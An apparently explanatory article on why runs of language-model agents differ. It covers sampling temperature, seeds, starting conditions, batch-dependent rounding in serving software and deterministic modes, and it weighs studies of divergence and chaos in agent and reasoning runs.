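# Sensitivity to sampling temperature and starting conditions in systems of interacting language-model agents

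## What are temperature and initial conditions in a system of language-model agents?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. Companies and researchers now build systems in which several language models work on a common task, such as researching a question or repairing software. Each model gets a role and instructions, and the models send one another messages. Running the same system twice on the same task can produce different results.

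Often the two runs differ only by a few synonyms, but sometimes they approach the task in quite different ways. The central question is when small differences between runs stay small, grow or vanish. Published results differ. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that when agents influence one another's song recommendations, groups drift apart from one another and their final favourites depend on early chance events. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three models talk freely for up to 1,000 rounds and found that independent runs stayed close in meaning.

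People who want a repeatable run usually control the temperature and the initial conditions. Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of each next word more or less random. Initial conditions are everything in place before the first step: instructions, the wording of the task, names, roles, memory and the order of speaking.

### How a model picks its next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "ing". GPT-2, a small early model still used in experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*). To produce a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on its context, which is all the text it has so far. A further step turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. That token is added to the end of the context, and the process repeats.

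The temperature enters when scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model is answering a question and can choose from only three tokens, "yes" with a score of 2.0, "no" with 1.9 and "maybe" with 0. At $T=1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. At $T=0.1$ every score is multiplied by ten before the exponential is taken. The probability of "yes" rises to 0.73, "no" falls to 0.27, and "maybe" falls to less than two in a billion.

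The odds between two tokens depend only on the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. For "yes" against "no", whose scores differ by 0.1, the odds are $e^{0.1/T}$, which is 1.1 to 1 at a temperature of 1, 2.7 to 1 at 0.1, and about 22,000 to 1 at 0.01. So a low temperature does not by itself make a model predictable. At 0.1, which many people would consider nearly deterministic, the model still answers "no" in more than one run in four because the two scores are close.

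*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the limits of the formula. At $T=1$, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. As $T$ grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling reduces to always choosing the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The formula divides by $T$, so software treats a setting of exactly zero as greedy decoding. The word "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula describes how often a warm object occupies each of its energy states. Farid points out that the match is exact if one reads a token's score as minus its energy.

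To choose each token, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. In a simple implementation of the example at $T=1$, a draw below 0.49 gives "yes", a draw from there up to 0.93 gives "no", and anything higher gives "maybe". A draw of 0.60 therefore gives "no" at $T=1$, but it gives "yes" at $T=0.1$. Computers generate these draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series of draws. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before the draw, which changes the probabilities but not the procedure.

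### From one model to a group

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

1. A program places the instructions and the task in the model's context.
2. The model writes some text.
3. If the text asks for a tool, such as a web search, ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the context.
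4. The model writes again with the longer context, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

In Anthropic's data, agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many as chats. Two runs can diverge at any of these tokens.

What one agent writes enters the context of others, and designers connect the agents in very different ways. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that makes a plan, hands parts of it to several subagents, waits for their reports and then either writes up the findings or creates more subagents. The subagents work in parallel and do not coordinate with each other. Kong and colleagues use three agents with no lead agent and no task. They speak in random order, and each works from a fixed instruction, an identity, the recent dialogue and a searchable memory of older dialogue.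 An odd phrase from one of Anthropic's subagents reaches the lead agent in a report and may go no further, while in the three-way conversation such a phrase can circulate for hundreds of rounds.

Farid describes text generation as a feedback process. The state of the process is the whole context, each new token changes that state, and the changed state sets the probabilities for the token after it. The description extends naturally to a group. Write $x_0$ for the initial conditions and $h_t = (m_1, \dots, m_t)$ for all the messages up to step $t$, counting the results of tools as messages. Then

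$$m_{t+1} = F(x_0, h_t, r_t, e_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, m_{t+1})$$

The function $F$ stands for everything the system does to produce one message: selecting the next speaker, assembling that speaker's context from the instructions and earlier messages, and running the model at the chosen temperature. The term $r_t$ stands for the random draws, and $e_t$ for small numerical differences that arise in the computers running the model. The next state depends on all earlier messages, so a remark at step 3 can still affect step 300. Real systems lose some of their history because a context has a maximum length. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory for this reason.

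The order of the messages can matter as well as their content. Li, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, sent a GPT-2 agent the same five questions in two orders at a temperature of 0.01. When the agent was asked whether vaccines are bad after four questions about hurting people, it answered that they are. When it was asked this first, it answered that the vaccine is a good thing. They attribute the difference to each message changing the agent before the next one arrives. This is one example from a small model with no safety training, so it doesn't show how often order matters.

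Nobody can follow a state of this size message by message. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) uses the standard approach from physics and describes a network of interacting models with equations for its average behaviour.

### Three reasons why two runs differ

Two runs of the same system can differ because of the random draws, the initial conditions or the serving computation. These have different causes and a user can do different things about each, so it is a mistake to group them together as "randomness", as people often do.

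A language model picks each token by **random sampling**, which users can usually control by setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed. Anthropic's documentation lists a temperature range from 0.0 to 1.0, with 1.0 as the default. Cohere, another model provider, lets users set a seed and says that consecutive requests with the same seed will return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. Some models offer no comparable setting. *Herding and Runaway Cascades* varied the temperature only for models that do not write out their reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning models had their own controls.

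Users can in principle control the **initial conditions**, but they change them all the time, often without thinking of it as a change, by rewording a sentence, renaming an agent or listing the options in another order. Researchers call such a small change a perturbation, and its effect can be large. Anthropic's engineers write that early in development a tweak to the instructions might raise a success rate from 30% to 80%, though they offer this as a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Some starting conditions also come from chance. Kong and colleagues shuffle the order of speaking, so a temperature of zero cannot make two of their runs identical unless the shuffle also has a fixed seed. Similarly, an agent that searches the web may get different results if the web has changed between runs.

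Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from sampling, but it does not make the answer robust to a different start. In the earlier example, if a harmless rewording raises the score of "no" from 1.9 to 2.1, the probability of "no" at a temperature of 1 rises from 0.44 to 0.49, which nobody would notice without a great many runs. With greedy decoding, the same rewording switches the answer from always "yes" to always "no". Near a tie, then, a slight shift in the scores can completely change the output at zero temperature.

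**The serving computation** is the arithmetic inside the data centre. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to how busy the server is, which ordinary users can't see or control. This is why Anthropic's documentation warns that even a temperature of 0.0 will not give fully deterministic results. The server's operator, or a user who runs an open model on their own machines, can remove this variation by rewriting the arithmetic routines so that the server's load doesn't affect the results.

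Once two runs differ by a single token, the text doesn't show what caused the difference. A rounding error or a random draw during sampling can change "yes" to "no", and the agents downstream receive the same "no" in either case. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one source of difference and hold the others fixed.

### Divergence, attractors, and the words "nonlinear" and "emergent"

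A run is one complete execution of a system, and its trajectory is the sequence of messages, actions or states that the system passes through. *Divergence* is the growth over time of the distance between two trajectories that began alike. Two runs have not diverged if the distance between them stays at one word throughout. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example of divergence in which an agent tried to fix the same software bug more than once, and an early difference in its output compounded until the runs followed fundamentally different strategies. The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate, and it is positive when they move apart.

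An *attractor* is a state or pattern towards which many different starts lead. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) gives a clear example. The experimenters picked 100 strings whose letters add up to 100 if A counts as 1 and Z as 26, from common words like TURKEY to nonsense like ZZXX. They ran a chain of ten steps from each string with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both models arrived at ATTITUDE within one or two steps from every start. As Farid notes, an agent that keeps its whole history never returns to an earlier state, because its context only grows. For such an agent, the recent text settles into a pattern, but the whole context does not.

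In a *nonlinear* system, an effect is not proportional to its cause. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent is to adopt an opinion at each level of support in its group, and found an S-shaped curve (a hyperbolic tangent). A few extra supporters change this probability a lot on the steep part of the curve, but hardly at all on the flat part, where the group is already close to unanimous.

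*Emergent* behaviour is a pattern in a group that does not appear when its members run alone. Li and colleagues sorted the output of GPT-2 agents into classes. One class made up about 4% of an agent's output when it ran alone, and about 25% when it received messages from a second copy of the same model that ignored its replies. The sender's own share stayed at about 4%, so the receiver was not copying the sender.

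Engineers use "emergent" more loosely. Anthropic applies the word to any behaviour that arises without specific programming, such as the unpredictable changes in subagents' behaviour that small changes to the lead agent can cause. This may be emergence in the stricter sense, or it may be sensitivity to instructions, which a single agent also has. To tell which it is, researchers would need to compare the system with the same agents running alone.

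## Why does the same request give different answers at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, but identical requests often produce different answers because rounding errors in the serving computation shift the scores. These errors depend on how busy the server is.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

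BF16, the 16-bit format in which people commonly run language models, keeps between two and three decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point out that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1, while the 32-bit format FP32 is off by less than one ten-millionth. More digits make the rounding errors smaller, but the result can still depend on the order of addition. The AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using the much more precise format of ordinary Python programs, and got 102 different sums. A single token's score depends on billions of additions, so its last digits depend on their order.

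### The order depends on how busy the server is

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch because its chips are much faster that way. Suppose a chip has 100 cores, units that can calculate at the same time, and each request needs one long sum. If the batch holds 200 requests, the software can give each sum to a single core, which adds the numbers from beginning to end. If the batch holds only five, using one core per sum would leave 95 idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds up the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

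*CoRun* (2026) defines a routine as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of what else is in the batch and where in the batch it sits. Thinking Machines lists three operations that usually lack this property: a step that rescales the model's internal numbers, matrix multiplication, and attention, which combines information from earlier tokens. Attention is the hardest to fix because its sums run over the context. The order of these sums can also depend on how the server splits a long context and whether it has kept intermediate results from an earlier request that began with the same text.

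The number of requests on a server changes from moment to moment, which changes the batch size and therefore the order in which numbers are added. This shifts a user's scores even when the user's request stays the same. In a multi-agent system, some of the load may come from the system itself, since agents that work in parallel can end up in the same batch.

Thinking Machines found that multiplying one row of a matrix alone gave a different result from multiplying the same row as part of a batch of 2,048, and the difference was the same every time. Engineers have usually attributed the variation to thousands of cores working in parallel and adding their parts in whatever order they finish, which is random. Some routines do work this way, but Thinking Machines says that a model producing text normally uses none of them. When it multiplied the same two large matrices on a graphics chip 1,000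 times, the results were identical to the last bit. They would have varied if the order in which cores finished had affected them.

I think it's worth being clear about what hangs on this.

If random timing were the cause, answers would also vary on a private machine with a single user. If Thinking Machines is right, a server that receives exactly the same requests in the same batches gives exactly the same answers, and the variation seems random only because users can't see the other requests. The explanation also covers the same problem on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips. Thinking Machines quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of the usual account, but their experiments changed the batch size and the hardware on purpose, so their results fit either explanation.

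### One thousand requests about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being the same.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At token 103, where the model began to name his birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. This split could produce only two versions, so most of the 80 must have diverged later.

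When Thinking Machines replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in this set-up, though the test covered only one prompt on one model. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved attention routine.

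### Why a near tie matters

Rounding errors are small, and at most tokens the top score is far enough ahead that they don't change which token is chosen. When two scores are close, a different batch can change the answer, as a harmless rewording did in the earlier "yes" and "no" example. If the batch lowers the score of "yes" from 2.0 to 1.8, the probability of "yes" falls from about 0.49 to 0.44 at a temperature of 1, but from 1 to 0 under greedy decoding.

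Fixing the seed at a temperature of 1 partly protects against a change in output. The same random draw produces a different token only if a boundary between tokens has moved past it. In this example, that happens for about 6% of draws, whereas under greedy decoding the token changes every time.

Yuan and colleagues show a real case similar in size to the 0.2 shift. Two runs of a model in BF16 produced the same text until the next word could be "know" or "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. When the percentages are converted back into scores, the gap between the two words differs by about 0.125 between the runs. That is exactly the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32, so if the scores lay in that range, one rounding step in one score would explain the flip.

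Longer answers give tokens more chances to flip. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping, the chance of at least one flip would be about 10% in 100 tokens, 63% in 1,000 and over 99.9% in 10,000. The rate is only illustrative and real tokens are not independent, but Microsoft likewise tells users of its OpenAI service that requests allowing longer outputs generally give less repeatable responses, even with a fixed seed. Systems of agents write far more tokens than a single chat, so they encounter many more near ties.

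### More digits make flips rarer

Yuan and colleagues measured how much the number format matters. They ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding. They tested each model on the same problems under all 12 combinations of two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

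For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point across the 12 conditions in BF16. In FP32 only 2.2% diverged, usually later in the text. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the length of the model's answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16 and did not vary in FP32. Correctness scores also varied.

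Answers from the two models that do not write out long reasoning varied much less in length. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation was about 210 tokens on the same competition problems. Different length limits explain part of this contrast, because the experimenters cut off those two models at 2,048 tokens and let the reasoning models write up to 32,768. But the reasoning models also had very small probability gaps between their top two tokens, which makes the top token more likely to change between runs.

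FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors so that they rarely change a token, although the order of addition can still vary. Batch invariance makes the errors the same every time without reducing their size. With either method, a model's answer can still depend on the numerical format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) studies how greedy outputs differ when the same model runs at different precisions, and proposes a correction that reduces the disagreement but doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

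### How a tiny change passes through the model

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked at what happens to a tiny difference inside the model. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then passes the numbers through a series of layers. The experimenters nudged the embedding $x$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$ and measured the effect on the final internal state $f$, from which the model computes its scores:

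$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\lVert f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x) \rVert}{\epsilon}$$

In an ideal model with exact arithmetic, $D$ would settle to a fixed value for each direction as $\epsilon$ shrank. In the real one they found three regimes, depending on the size of the nudge:

- **Constant.** The smallest nudges disappear in rounding, and the final state is identical to the last bit. In FP32 the limit was around $10^{-10}$ for the prompt they mapped.
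- **Chaotic.** Slightly larger nudges survive the first rounding, and errors then grow through the layers. The direction of the nudge hardly matters, because rounding errors dominate the result.
- **Signal-dominated.** With large nudges, such as 0.1, the model's real response outweighs the rounding, and some directions have much more effect than others.

The transition from constant to chaotic is abrupt. As the experimenters increased the nudge in minute steps, most steps changed nothing and a few produced a sudden jump. The median sensitivity in their tests was therefore exactly zero, while the mean ran into the hundreds of thousands or millions because it came from dividing small jumps by far smaller steps. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest change in the final state was about 0.015. The top token's lead over the second averaged about 0.54, with a reported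 minimum of 0.50, so the jumps on these prompts were far too small to change the answer.

Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding of the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal scores. They then mapped which token won on a fine grid of further changes to the embedding, none larger than $10^{-8}$ along either axis. The map was speckled. About 16% of neighbouring cells had different winners, and there were roughly 800 to 870 separate regions. Exact arithmetic should produce something like a smooth line with one token winning on each side.

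These maps show that the winner is practically unpredictable close to a tie, but not how often a model gets that close, because the experimenters built the tie by hand. Users also can't change an embedding by as little as $10^{-8}$ by rewording a request. The study covers only two models, and it tested one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, on only ten prompts per dataset.

Islam and colleagues' conclusion that higher precision only moves the boundaries between the regimes is compatible with the near-perfect repeatability that Yuan and colleagues found in FP32. Rounding errors in FP32 can still change which token is chosen when the top candidates are close enough to tied, but the errors are so small that ordinary text seldom contains a tie that close.

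Islam and colleagues also suggest that numerical instability causes a significant share of the failures of multi-agent systems, but they did not test any such system. Their argument mostly concerns agents that exchange embeddings, whereas most agents exchange text. Between agents that exchange text, a rounding difference spreads only if it changes a token, because otherwise the next agent reads the same words.

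### Which software and services offer repeatable answers

People who run open models themselves can now switch on a deterministic mode in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs that leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which the developers have checked it, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that its mode also works above temperature zero. The software computes pseudo-random noise from the seed, adds it to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so the same request with the same seed gives the same sample.

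In the developers' own tests, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials of a prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode, but only one output in every test in the deterministic mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results from an independent check. They compared the full lists of scores bit for bit while varying the batch and the reuse of cached text. The table shows how many comparisons matched when both serving programs used the same attention routine.

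| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, batch varied | Llama 3.1 8B, cache reused | Gemma 3 4B, batch varied | Gemma 3 4B, cache reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 of 296 | 3 of 14 | 70 of 296 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 193 of 296 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 of 296 | 4 of 14 | 81 of 296 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 206 of 296 | 10 of 14 |
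| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 | 296 of 296 | 14 of 14 |

With this routine, both modes worked perfectly on Llama but partly failed on Gemma 3, which is not on vLLM's list of checked models. Scores can differ without changing any token, so these figures overstate how often a user would see a different answer. Qin and colleagues wrote Vosti themselves and supply a formal proof that it is deterministic. The cache columns matter for agents because they resend their growing history to the model at every step and so often reuse cached text.

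These modes are optional mainly because they are slower. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends its mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output can slow down the other requests in its batch, with total throughput falling by 56%. Newer designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* pads batches to a repeatable shape so that the server can keep using its fast routines. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report response times per token 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard ones, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. These are the developers' own measurements, but if they hold up, speed will be a much weaker reason to leave determinism off.

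Users of commercial models have less control. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes the seed as a beta feature that makes a "best effort" at repeatability but does not guarantee it. Each response includes a fingerprint that identifies the server configuration, and OpenAI says outputs will mostly be identical when the seed, settings and fingerprint match. Microsoft gives the same warning for its version of the service. Cohere promises identical tokens for a fixed seed, but this is the company's own claim.

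With some newer models, users can't request greedy decoding. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many providers' models. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of a wording change on a committee of agents, for example, therefore needs an open model and a deterministic mode that works for it.

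## How does a small difference grow as an agent works, and is the growth chaos?

Once two runs differ by a token, the effect depends on what the agent does next. Suppose two runs of an agent are answering a customer's question about a software product. Their text is identical until one run writes that it will look up "audit logs" and the other "admin reports". The difference then passes through the agent's loop:

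1. The new words enter the context, and the model chooses every later token with them in view.
2. The model writes a tool call, and the two runs send different words to the search engine.
3. The search engine returns different pages, so a difference of two words may become a difference of several pages.
4. The model plans its next step from those pages. One run may have its answer and stop, while the other searches again.

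A model without tools often comes back to the same content after a small difference. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both lead into a biography of Feynman. A tool makes this less likely because it adds text to one run that the other run never receives. But two different searches can return the same page, and then the difference may shrink again.

### Where the runs of a deployed system split

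In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe measured how often this happens in a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation. The system's model chooses what to search for, how many searches to send at once and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. They then had another language model judge whether the two answers in each of the 45 pairs per question conveyed the same thing.

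The answers differed in 8,092 pairs, about a quarter of the total. For each of these pairs, the researchers lined up the logs of the two runs and found the first step where their actions differed.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Number, type or content of searches | 43.9% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
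| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common cause of a split was a difference in the number of searches in the first round, which accounts for 20.1% of the pairs. For example, when asked about the admin and usage reporting in one product, one run sent four searches, including some about audit logs and analytics, and another sent three narrower ones. At least 42% of the pairs had split by the end of the first round. Coding agents also split early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

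The first difference between two runs may not be the reason their answers differ. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs with equivalent answers, so their figures don't show how often those pairs also began with different numbers of searches. If they often did, the number of searches matters less than the 20.1% share implies. Rerunning the questions with the number of searches fixed would settle how much it matters, but the paper leaves this to future work. The shares also depend on the paper's cut-offs for counting two searches or two pieces of reasoning as different. Some of the variation may come from the computation used to serve the model rather than from sampling.

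A late difference can matter as much as an early one. Two runs asked "what is a development sandbox?" followed the same search procedure, but one answered that production sandboxes cannot be reset and the other that they can, with caution. The researchers found 185 pairs of runs that stated contradictory facts with no earlier difference in their logs.

Most differences, however, did not change the result. The system found the correct documentation page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten for 50.9%, so whether it found the page varied between runs for only 18.5% of questions. In 89.8% of the runs that found the right page, the agent kept searching afterwards, which gave it many unnecessary chances to diverge.

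### Forks in longer tasks

Longer tasks can produce much larger differences. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 web applications, such as accounting software and customer databases. Most tasks take over 100 steps, and the testers restored the applications to the same state before every run. In three attempts at a task about an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro was consistent but did badly, scoring 0.10 every time.

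Shi and colleagues attribute the variation to "bifurcation". At certain points the agent has to choose which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form, or whether to retry a failed step. A small difference in sampling can change the choice, and a run that then spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough steps left to recover. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They could do so by restarting many runs from just before and just after a suspected bifurcation and comparing how much the scores vary.

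In mathematics, "bifurcation" has the stricter meaning of a change in the kind of long-run behaviour when a setting crosses a threshold, such as when a steady state becomes an oscillation. The forks in these office tasks occur while all the settings stay the same, so they are not bifurcations in this sense.

One of their cases shows how an early entry can spoil later work. Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a client company, Arcturus Digital, in accounting software. It also filled in the contact person's name, so the software created a record for a person, Elena Vasquez. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that record. Fifty-two steps later, it opened a report that listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000, and treated this as confirmation that everything was correct. The automatic checks searched for the company and found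 nothing. The record was worth one point out of 33, but four later checks worth nine points failed because of it.

In the expense task, the same model left a bill dated one day too early. The date check failed, but the checks on the bill's payment and balance passed. Both mistakes were small when the agent made them, but the wrong customer did more damage because every invoice refers to the customer. Nothing later in the expense task depended on the exact date. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one knows which later steps will use it.

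### The Lyapunov exponent and the definition of chaos

Physicists have a standard measure for how fast small differences grow, the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$:

$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $d(0)$ is the initial distance between two trajectories and $d(t)$ is the distance after $t$ steps. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 per step, the gap grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, in 20 steps and about 22,000 in 100 steps. If $\lambda$ is −0.1, the gap shrinks to about 14% of its original size in 20 steps. The formula only works while the gap is small, because two trajectories in a limited space can't move apart forever. Strictly, $\lambda$ is the long-run average growth rate for a gap that starts infinitely small.

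When a gap grows exponentially, predicting far ahead requires knowing the starting conditions very precisely. At $\lambda = 0.1$ per step, making the starting gap a million times smaller delays the separation by only about 138 steps.

A positive exponent is not enough for chaos, which strictly requires three things:

- **A deterministic rule.** The current state completely fixes the next one. Two series of coin tosses soon differ, but that is chance and not chaos.
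- **Bounded motion.** The system stays within a limited region. The gap between two savings accounts with the same interest rate grows exponentially, but only because both balances grow without limit.
- **Lasting sensitivity.** Nearby trajectories keep separating on average, and the motion never settles into a repeating cycle. A ball on a ridge can roll into either valley after a tiny push, but once it lies at the bottom, another tiny push makes no difference.

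A simple rule that meets all three is to take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten and drop the digit before the decimal point, so that 0.7182... becomes 0.182.... The rule involves no chance, the result stays between 0 and 1, and a small gap between two numbers grows tenfold at every step, so $\lambda$ is about 2.3. For almost every starting number, the sequence never repeats.

The documentation system and the office agents can't be used to establish chaos, because a test for chaos needs a system without random draws and their models sample tokens at random. Their forks may be more like the ball on the ridge than like chaos.

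### Reasoning text: a long wait and then a jump

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They changed the prompt's embeddings by a tiny random amount, ran the model with greedy decoding, and measured the distance between pairs of runs in the model's internal states and in the meaning of the sentences.

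In a chaotic system, the distance between two runs should grow at a roughly steady exponential rate until it levels off. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the distance between their internal states instead stayed small or even shrank while both runs produced the same tokens, so the exponent over this stretch was negative. When one token differed, the distance jumped and soon levelled off. Exponential curves fitted the data poorly, and Jaca and colleagues conclude that they can't robustly estimate the exponent $\lambda$ because text consists of separate tokens. They suggest measuring the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

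They still describe their results as "hallmark signatures of chaos" and have other evidence for it. Inside the model, attention and the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) can enlarge small changes, while normalization, which rescales the internal numbers, limits how large those changes become. Chaotic systems combine stretching and confinement in a similar way. Plots of when a run returns close to an earlier internal state also resemble those of the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model and the standard example of chaos. These similarities make chaos a reasonable hypothesis, but its definition depends on lasting exponential separation, which they could not measure.

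Another of their experiments counts against chaos. They limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to:

- With a window of one token, the runs never diverged.
- With a very small window, they diverged almost immediately.
- With a medium window, they again never diverged within the length of the test.
- With a large window, they diverged after a delay.

With the medium window, the nudge's effect disappeared because the model wrote enough identical tokens in both runs to push the nudged prompt out of the window before any token changed. A chaotic system would enlarge a single nudge at the start by itself, but here the nudge had to stay in the window. With a large window, the altered prompt slightly shifts the scores at every step until the model reaches a near tie between tokens. This looks more like a constant small bias than a gap that grows by itself. All these comparisons of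 whole runs come from one small model, so other models may behave differently.

### A loop that feeds back averages instead of tokens

Removing separate tokens may make chaos easier to measure. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which the model never picks a token. The loop averages all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the result back as the next input. In the earlier example at $T=1$, the input would be a blend of 49% "yes", 44% "no" and 7% "maybe". Soft Thinking, a reasoning method, uses the same idea. Jones kept the prompt fixed and, at every step, replaced the single averaged embedding that followed it, so the context never grew.

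This loop contains no random draws, so the temperature has a different role from the one it has in sampling. It only changes the weights in the average. At a very high temperature, every token has almost the same weight, so the average is almost the same whatever went in. Two different starts therefore come together. Jones proves that the loop contracts, meaning that every step brings any two states closer, whenever

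$$T > \frac{D^2 L}{4}$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two token embeddings and $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can enlarge a small change in its input. The proof multiplies three factors that together limit how much one step can stretch a gap. The network contributes at most $L$, the spread of the embeddings at most $D^2/4$, and the temperature $1/T$. If the product is below one, every gap shrinks, and all starts lead to the same fixed point.

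The proof is rigorous, but it assumes the worst case at every step. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold is at least 2,700, while the highest temperature at which Jones observed chaos without further interference was about 1.9. The result also does not cover ordinary sampling, where a higher temperature makes runs less alike.

At moderate temperatures, the loop appears to be chaotic. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. In four long series of tests, chaos occurred at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interrupted by ranges where the behaviour repeated. Jones also steered the models by adding a fixed vector to their internal state, which widened the chaotic regions. In one such region, the median $\lambda$ was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a gap of $10^{-10}$ would take about 77 steps to grow ten-billionfold. When Jones started copies of seven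 chaotic loops $10^{-10}$ away from the originals, the most probable tokens first differed after 10 to 151 steps.

The loop also has bifurcations in the strict sense. As the steering strength changed, one pattern that repeated every 3 steps began to repeat only every 6 steps, then every 12, 24 and so on, until it became chaotic. The gaps in steering strength between successive doublings shrank by a factor that approached Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669, which appears in a large class of simple chaotic systems. The last measured value was 4.6688. A measurement error would be unlikely to produce this number, so it is some of the best evidence that the loop is chaotic.

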